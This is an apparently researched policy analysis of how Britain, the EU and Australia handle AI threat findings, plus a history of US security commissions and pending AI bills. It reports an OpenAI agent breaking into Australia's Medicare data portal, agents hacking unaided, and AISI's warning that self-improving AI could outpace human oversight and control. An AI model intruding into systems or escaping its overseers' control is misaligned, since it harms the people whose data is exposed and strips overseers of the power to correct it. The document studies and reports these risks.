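The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter on November 29, and he published it the next day. The letter was narrower than a full threat review because it came from a single body, but it went straight to the head of government. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, and he was due to answer questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on November 30. The DWP attack had happened the previous week. AISI wrote to brief him on the growing risks, probably with the hearing in mind, but the letter was mainly about how companies develop AI.

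AISI worried that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees AI agents that do almost six eight-hour workdays of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

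If that happened, each model could build a better successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. AISI thought this had come "a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Even partial automation could be dangerous. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other models do the checking, and mistakes could affect the next generation of models. Governments might learn of this late, because companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some.

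AISI concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this. It had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. But shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and models are still bad at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of AISI's figures were the companies' own estimates, and AISI has no power to make the companies prove these.

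AISI's research offers some independent support. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to less than five months. The strongest models released since then are improving even faster. Hacking differs from AI research, but both require long stretches of unaided programming.

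Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the country's most senior civil servant to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defenses. He also wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk, but these will be voluntary.

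It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it took both the DWP attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack clearly did more than the letter to prompt the cyber review.

None of these steps gave a regulator new powers over AI research, where AISI thinks the danger lies. Burnham has good reason to try diplomacy, since most of the leading labs are American. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law on automated AI research could apply to at least one leading lab.

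### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's member states remain responsible for national security, so the EU relies on scientists to identify dangerous models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those rules with advice from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

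The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, it needs reason to suspect one of two things:

- The model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level.
- The model meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. The act presumes this if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate other models with comparable capabilities or impact.

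The second ground is useful for models that are cheap to train but surprisingly capable, because the computing threshold would miss them.

A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must give a contact at the developer, describe the facts, explain the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the panel lacks evidence, a third of its members can authorize a request that the Commission demand information from the developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

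Once the panel has issued an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but doesn't have to. It must first inform a board of member states' representatives (ai-act-law.eu), and Article 90 sets no deadline. This gives the Commission much more freedom than the FCC has when it receives a finding for its Covered List. Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Commission can do.

If the panel warns that a model can hack into banks, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand the developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check whether the developer is complying with the act. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

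Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, including members of the panel, and can require access to the model through its normal interface or by other technical means, including source code. Neither CAISI nor AISI has comparable powers.

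Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

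The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert yet, so it is unclear how quickly the Commission would go from a warning to a restriction. In a case like the bank example, the Commission might need weeks to get and read the documents alone.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, grew out of a Commission proposal to expand the AI Office's role in supervising finished products. The office would have taken over from national authorities in supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A single office would then have supervised both a chatbot and the model behind it. The proposal would not have made alerts binding.

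The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission would have much less power over a model that a company used only for research inside an American laboratory. That is one of the dangers AISI described to Burnham.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In December 2025 the Australian government dropped its proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing laws. It set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and said his government would legislate national AI standards.

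The Australian government was already planning a law when it learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the authorities until September 10. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that ministers then set up a working group to look for gaps in the laws on reporting, enforcement and cyber defense. The group was also to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, which government sources thought unlikely from the start.

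The government also commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. On November 10 it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it has not released the full report. Albanese suggested that the report was withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the cabinet had agreed to the changes only that morning, and that journalists had to question Albanese before they could study the recommendations.

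Existing bodies received fairly modest instructions. The Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments are to work with the federal police on options for changing the criminal law. The government will also clarify when its own agencies must report vulnerabilities and cyber incidents. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had taken four days in September to investigate the breach and report it to the country's cyber intelligence agency. That delay is reasonable to fix, but it was short compared with OpenAI's.

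The main proposal is a new AI safety regulator. It could impose large fines on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models, so the regulator would get much of its evidence from a separate body. The government hasn't explained what the regulator would be required to do if an assessment were worrying.

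The reporting rule would fill a gap. Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours (TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026), but in this case OpenAI's agent was the intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). Under the government's plan, companies that reported promptly would get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, lawyers might advise a company to stay silent as long as possible.

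The review also suggested a new offense of failing to prevent harm. A company could be guilty if its model acted harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has a similar offense for foreign bribery. The new offense would avoid the problem of proving intent, which American prosecutors also face when an agent hacks by itself. Courts would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and there is little settled practice for AI agents.

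None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's liability for the June breach. The federal police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened an investigation.

Ministers plan to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027. In September Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had hoped to introduce it by the end of 2026. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives but will need votes from other parties in the Senate. The opposition welcomed the announcement in general terms but warned the government not to stifle innovation.

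Qualified staff may be harder to find than funding. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate incidents, and how the government would know these people were competent.

### Speed, legal force and safeguards

| | Britain | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the threat | AISI, the NCSC and other agencies | The scientific panel and the AI Office | Government agencies, with the AI Safety Institute |
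| Who can change a regulator's task | Ministers, within existing law | The Commission, for the AI Office; EU lawmakers for larger changes | Ministers, within existing law |
| Who can change its budget | Ministers, with the Commons' approval | The European Parliament and national governments | Ministers, with both houses' approval |
| Who can give it new powers | Parliament | The European Parliament and national governments, on a Commission proposal | Parliament |
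| Main change in 2026 | More money for AISI; an AI clause in an unfinished bill | Panel appointed; power to enforce the rules on models | Plans for a regulator and new offenses |
| Effect of a threat finding on a developer | No direct legal effect | Can lead to a formal investigation | No direct legal effect |

Britain moved fastest on money and reorganization, promising £120 million for AISI 12 days after the October package. Australia accepted the review's recommendations less than seven weeks after setting up its working group. These timelines are a poor guide to how soon a regulator will be able to compel an AI company to do anything. Britain's cyber bill is more than a year old, and Australia hasn't introduced its AI bill yet.

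The EU took much longer to prepare. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the panel's members took up their posts five years later. But the EU already has powers in law, so it wouldn't need new legislation to act on a new threat finding. If Britain or Australia found a dangerous model now, ministers would mostly have to negotiate with its developer.

The EU also has the clearest safeguards. The panel's members must declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel must give reasons for an alert and publish its opinions, apart from confidential business information. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

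AISI has no comparable statutory duties. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work, but a minister's promise is weaker than a legal duty. According to a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained in September 2026 that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and then offered a date during a recess. Burnham published AISI's warning within a day, which Albanese has not done with the Australian review, but Burnham could have withheld it.

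Stronger powers may also make companies more reluctant to offer their products. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These differences are modest, and Britain was affected despite having no AI law like the EU's, so regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, a country without access to a model can't use it to find security holes in its own networks.

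All three governments depend heavily on access to American models. The EU can fine developers that refuse to give its experts access, which gives it more bargaining power than Britain or Australia. But if the US government ordered an American company to deny foreigners access to a model, as it did with Anthropic in June, the company might have to choose between paying a European fine and breaking American export law.

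## When have past reviews changed policy?

American presidents and Congresses have commissioned reviews of national dangers for decades. Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006 and found that a surprising number had changed policy, though many people in Washington assume such reports are ignored. This happened mostly when a disaster or scandal had already put officials under pressure to act.

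### Fifty-one commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama counted temporary panels that could only give advice, had to report within four years and included at least one private citizen. He left out the commissions that draw up lists of military bases to close, because they have some formal power. The president and Congress have to accept or reject those lists without revising them.

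He measured a panel's influence partly by checking whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. In 209 interviews, he also asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate a panel's impact on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61. A 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

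Crises made the biggest difference. Panels that the executive branch created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations carried out, on average, compared with around 31% for panels not prompted by a crisis. These figures come from *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Tama also found that executive panels had more influence than congressional ones, because presidents can appoint them faster and their members disagree less. Narrow mandates also helped, since commissioners find it easier to agree on a few proposals and campaign for them.

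Politicians sometimes, perhaps often, set up commissions to avoid blame or postpone a decision, as Tama concedes in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. Kitts (2005), in *Presidential Commissions and National Security*, describes how presidents use them to deflect criticism and keep control of policy. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this was only part of the explanation. In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), she argued that presidents use some commissions to win public support for a plan they already have, some to get information, and others to broker agreement among groups fighting over a policy.

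A panel that a president appoints to deflect blame can still have a large effect. In early 2004, inspectors told Congress that they had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Within days, President George W. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission to examine the intelligence on such weapons, mainly to protect his reelection campaign. When the commission sent him 74 proposals in March 2005, he told agency heads to report their plans for each one to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend. She met with them repeatedly to press them to act.

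FBI Director Robert Mueller opposed a proposal to combine his intelligence and counterterrorism divisions under the budget authority of the director of national intelligence, but Bush overruled him. The Justice Department also got a new national security division. Officials from both agencies told Tama that these changes would not have happened without the report. But Bush was rearranging his own departments, which is much easier than giving one of them power over private companies.

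The scores need some caution because they rest on a median of six interviews per commission, and as few as two, so one generous official could raise a score a good deal. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, pointed to a 2000 commission on terrorism that scored 3.08 even though the government had adopted none of its main proposals a year and a half later. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, which he thought had done more, scored 2.78. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he isn't neutral, but the comparison still casts some doubt on Tama's scores.

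Tama also counts a recommendation as a success once the government adopts it, even if nobody carries it out properly. Zegart used a stricter test on twelve reviews of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 2001. She found that intelligence agencies had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations about them and done nothing about 268. Tama replied that the 1990s had few crises big enough to force reform, which is compatible with her findings.

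It is also hard to know how far his findings apply to the White House task force on AI. He thinks commissions get their influence from being independent, prestigious and bipartisan. The task force has prestige, but most of its members work for the president it advises.

### Five reviews and what followed

| Review | Main finding | Wait | What prompted action | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, April 1950 | The Soviet Union would soon be able to do serious damage to the United States with nuclear weapons | 11 weeks until the war | North Korea's invasion of South Korea | Budget: military appropriations more than tripled |
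| Hart-Rudman Commission, January 2001 | An attack on American soil was likely within 25 years | 22 months until a law | The September 11 attacks | Mandate: a new homeland security department |
| 9/11 Commission, July 2004 | Agencies had failed to share information | 5 months until a law | The same attacks, and an election | Mandate and some budget power: a director of national intelligence |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission, March 2020 | The country was badly prepared for a major cyberattack | Under 10 months until a law | The annual defense bill | Mandate and limited powers: a national cyber director, and subpoenas for CISA |
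| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | The country was not prepared to compete with China in AI | 17 months until a major law | Chip shortages and rivalry with China | Budget: subsidies for chip factories |

NSC-68 is the closest of the five in form to the present task force, because senior officials wrote it in secret for the president. Truman requested it in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Paul Nitze and his staff at the State Department wrote most of it and called for a rapid military buildup without estimating its cost. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who had staked his reputation on cutting spending, objected to the whole review. Truman asked for cost estimates and left his budget unchanged.

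North Korea invaded the South on June 25. Truman adopted NSC-68 as policy in September, and Congress, which had been considering a military budget of about $13 billion for fiscal 1951, provided about $48 billion. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said that Korea "came along and saved us". Much of the money would have come without NSC-68, because the country was at war, but a good deal of it went to nuclear weapons and forces in Europe, as Nitze had wanted.

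The Hart-Rudman Commission's report took longer to have an effect. Its leaders, former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, proposed a national homeland security agency. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing, and the press barely covered the report. After the September 11 attacks eight months later, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), another article by Tama.

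Bush first set up a White House office in October 2001 under Tom Ridge, who could coordinate agencies but not give them orders. By June 2002 Bush had changed his mind and proposed a department, and in November Congress put 22 organizations and about 180,000 employees into it. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission. That may slightly overstate the commission's influence, since Ridge's difficulties were also an argument for a department. But the commission had a detailed plan ready when Congress wanted one, and plans written during an emergency are usually worse.

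Congress and President Bush created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks. Its members issued a unanimous report in July 2004, during a presidential campaign, and Bush's opponent, John Kerry, endorsed their proposals within days. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the main proposals, which were to create a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism center. Public support changed their minds, and in December Bush signed a law creating both.

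Before the 9/11 Commission, the House and Senate intelligence committees investigated many of the same failures, but their inquiry changed policy much less. Its members split over whom to blame. The 9/11 commissioners stayed united and kept lobbying after their official work ended.

The 9/11 Commission got a weaker director of national intelligence than it wanted. The Pentagon ran most of the intelligence budget and had strong allies on the armed services committees. Congress therefore limited how much money the director could move between agencies, and told the president to make sure the new powers were used in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" department heads' legal responsibilities. This provision works much like the savings clause in an executive order, but because it is in a statute, a later president can't remove it by signing a new order. In December 2005, the former commissioners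 graded the government's progress on their 41 recommendations and gave five Fs and twelve Ds.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the best evidence that a review can succeed without a disaster. Congress created it in a 2018 defense law and gave seats to four legislators, four executive branch officials and six outside experts. *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the commission's report lacked the political force that September 11 had given the 9/11 Commission. That was true, but the commissioners had prepared for it by turning 54 of their 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation.

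The commission also had members who could put its proposals into the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Langevin chaired an armed services subcommittee, and Senator Angus King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. FDD counts 22 of the commission's provisions in the next bill, while Good Authority counts 25 recommendations. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. The pandemic may have helped by disrupting other groups' lobbying. The huge SolarWinds hack of government networks became public two days after the Senate had approved the final text, too late to help.

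On the commission's recommendation, Congress created the national cyber director and let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. In 2022, after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline, Congress also adopted the commission's proposal to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the requirement into effect.

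Some of the commission's successes have not lasted. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the government had fully carried out about 35% of the 82 recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier. Another 34% were close to full implementation, and 17% were on track. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations once counted as fully implemented had lost that status, after staff cuts at CISA and the loss of money and expertise at the State Department. FDD's memo, published less than two weeks before the report, put implementation at three-quarters. The report's detailed count is probably more reliable, although the former commission staff who produce it also have an interest in the result.

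The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had a mixed record. It recommended a 40% tax credit for building chip factories, and in August 2022 Congress enacted a 25% credit along with about $39 billion in subsidies. It also recommended tighter limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and BIS imposed broad new limits that October under powers it already had. It is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves, because the pandemic's chip shortages and the rivalry with China had built wide support for both ideas.

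The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had less success with ideas that only it was pushing. Congress did not set up its proposed academy to train government technologists or its White House council on technology competition. The commission also wanted nondefense spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. A bipartisan group of senators under Chuck Schumer endorsed the same figure in 2024, but Congress did not provide the money. None of the commission's big successes gave a regulator power over AI developers, though it had asked for little such power, and its members were more worried about losing a race than about accidents.

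### Why agencies and committees resist

People who lose staff or influence in a reform have good reason to fight it, and they usually know the details better than the reviewers do. Mueller defended the FBI's control over its own divisions, and the Pentagon defended its intelligence budget. Sometimes officials can't tell whether a reform will work. In *Implementing Change*, Zegart argues that this is especially hard to judge in intelligence agencies, which have to make choices with very uncertain information.

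Overlapping mandates make resistance easier. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi point out that Congress often gives several agencies parts of the same problem. They generally prefer coordinating the agencies through duties to consult, agreements and joint rules to merging them. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency and the traffic safety agency issued joint standards for cars so that manufacturers did not face two conflicting sets.

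Those two agencies could each write binding rules, so each had a reason to take the other seriously. An agency that only has a right to be consulted has much less power. Freeman and Rossi describe stronger forms of consultation, in which an agency must publicly answer another's advice or get its agreement before acting. Under Trump's June order, the NSA and its partners had to consult NIST about the tests for frontier models, but they did not need its agreement.

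The national cyber director has had the same problem. The 2025 FDD report found that the office was good at bringing agencies together but could not enforce decisions, coordinate agencies' cyber spending or resolve conflicts between their regulations. Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross, who had held the post since August 2025, left in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security. He had been one of the two White House officials reportedly overseeing CAISI.

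Trump said he "didn't think that person was good enough". He has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as a replacement, and Jay Clayton is filling in, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Clayton therefore holds one job that exists because of the 9/11 Commission and another that exists because of the Solarium Commission, while also running the AI task force. This should reduce the number of people who have to agree, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to tell him he is wrong.

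Conflict between agencies can be useful. The law professors Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell argue in *Agencies as Adversaries* (2017) that Congress sometimes sets agencies against each other on purpose. An agency that has to answer a rival may find better evidence and has a harder time hiding its mistakes. But these conflicts cause delay, and officials can spend a lot of effort fighting one another.

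Reviews have changed policy in air safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and often criticizes the Federal Aviation Administration, but it can't regulate airlines. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, and by the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. The board has the advantage of usually reporting after a crash, when the crisis is obvious.

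Congressional committees protect their jurisdiction at least as carefully as agencies do. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the homeland security department answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged each chamber to put one committee in charge of homeland security. The Solarium Commission recommended new committees on cybersecurity. Congress adopted many of the two commissions' proposals for reorganizing the executive branch, but very few of their proposals for changing its own structure.

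### AI bills and the new Congress

The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and safety rules for frontier models, so the House might have sent it to as many as eight committees. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

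Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance but left the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July. As Saxena describes it, the bill would require developers to disclose details of their frontier models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the authorities and let independent organizations check their work. American regulators currently lack this kind of power over developers.

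The most disputed question is what happens to state laws. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Doing so might produce a stronger bill, but she would lose the Republican whose support made it bipartisan.

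A gentler House Republican proposal, Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. If a majority of its members voted to investigate an incident, the board would look for the cause and recommend ways to prevent another. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not regulate or enforce rules, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

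A recent precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, created on President Biden's orders, which published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A bill cosponsored by Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would create a new board by statute, which would make it harder to abolish. The bill might also encourage companies to be candid. But CISA would house the board, which is a poor arrangement if CISA's own mistakes contributed to an incident. The board's findings would carry more weight if Congress required regulators to answer them in writing, as the transportation secretary has to answer air crash investigators.

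Republicans on the same committee introduced three other bills. One would have CISA help agencies see what AI agents are running on their networks and shut them off if necessary. Another would bring experts from companies, universities and laboratories into CISA, and a third would confirm CISA's responsibility for the information technology sector. All three would make CISA more capable without giving it any power over companies that develop frontier models.

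Any bill that hasn't become law by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The task force's report is due about six weeks later, when new committee chairs will be deciding what to work on. The timing is good for a review, even if the chairs mostly want material for hearings about the administration.

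Democrats will still need some Republicans. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and even ending a Senate filibuster would take four. This is one reason to put AI provisions in the annual defense bill, as the Solarium commissioners did with their own proposals. Members of both parties are already trying to add chip export limits to the current bill.

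Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost a leadership election to Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

House Democrats had this argument in 2007, the last time their party took both chambers of Congress from a Republican president's party. Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". They compromised on a committee that could hold hearings but not write bills.

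A select committee can do more if it controls a bill's final text. In 2002, House leaders created one to combine a dozen committees' recommendations on the homeland security department into a single bill, which the House passed in July. An AI committee with that power could put the eleven bills back together. Without that power, it would mostly give members another place to question witnesses. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to respond quickly to AI incidents, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

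### Which conditions hold up?

Of the factors that might help a review change policy, a crisis has the strongest evidence. Tama's statistics and Zegart's dismal results for the 1990s support it, as do NSC-68 and Hart-Rudman, whose proposals weren't acted on until a disaster occurred. The Solarium Commission is the main evidence that a crisis isn't necessary. Nor is a crisis enough by itself. After riots devastated Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission, which blamed white racism for conditions in the ghettos. Its report sold more than two million copies but, according to Wilson Quarterly, produced no significant change in policy.

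A review needs a powerful supporter, and the Kerner Commission did not have one in President Johnson, who disliked its findings. Townsend had the president's backing when she pressed the FBI, and Lieberman chaired the committee that handled his homeland security bill. The evidence for this pattern is good but a little circular, since hardly any proposal becomes law without someone pushing it. NSC-68 also shows that a powerful supporter may not be enough, because Acheson was one of the most powerful people in Washington and still needed the Korean War to get its policies adopted.

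Draft legislation greatly helped the Solarium Commission, and it takes little effort to write. Such drafts matter less when a president can carry out the advice by giving orders, as Bush mostly could with Robb-Silberman. Unanimity probably helps too. Only 11 of 18 members backed the final proposals of President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt, and Congress did not adopt them. But more than two-thirds of the panels in Tama's study were unanimous, including many that achieved little.

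The case for executive sponsorship and a narrow mandate is weaker. Both factors helped on average in Tama's sample, but Congress created the 9/11 and Solarium commissions and gave both broad mandates. A president may also be more likely to appoint a panel when he already expects to like its advice, in which case the panel's success would be due more to his existing views than to his sponsorship.

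These reviews have seldom led to new regulatory powers over private companies, so there is very little evidence on what it takes to get them. The clearest examples among the five cases are CISA's subpoena power and the incident-reporting law, and both came from a commission that had written the legislation itself. Most of the other changes moved money or rearranged agencies. Tama suggests that security reforms are easier to pass because they don't directly affect most Americans. Rules for AI developers, however, would directly affect some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford extensive lobbying.

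This year's emergencies have followed a similar pattern. Townhall reports that in November, about a week after a string of outages at government agencies and large companies, the White House said CISA was lifting limits on hiring, with a plan to hire 200 essential staff and at least 400 more. By then, the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI developers to report safety incidents, had been in the Energy and Commerce Committee for four months.
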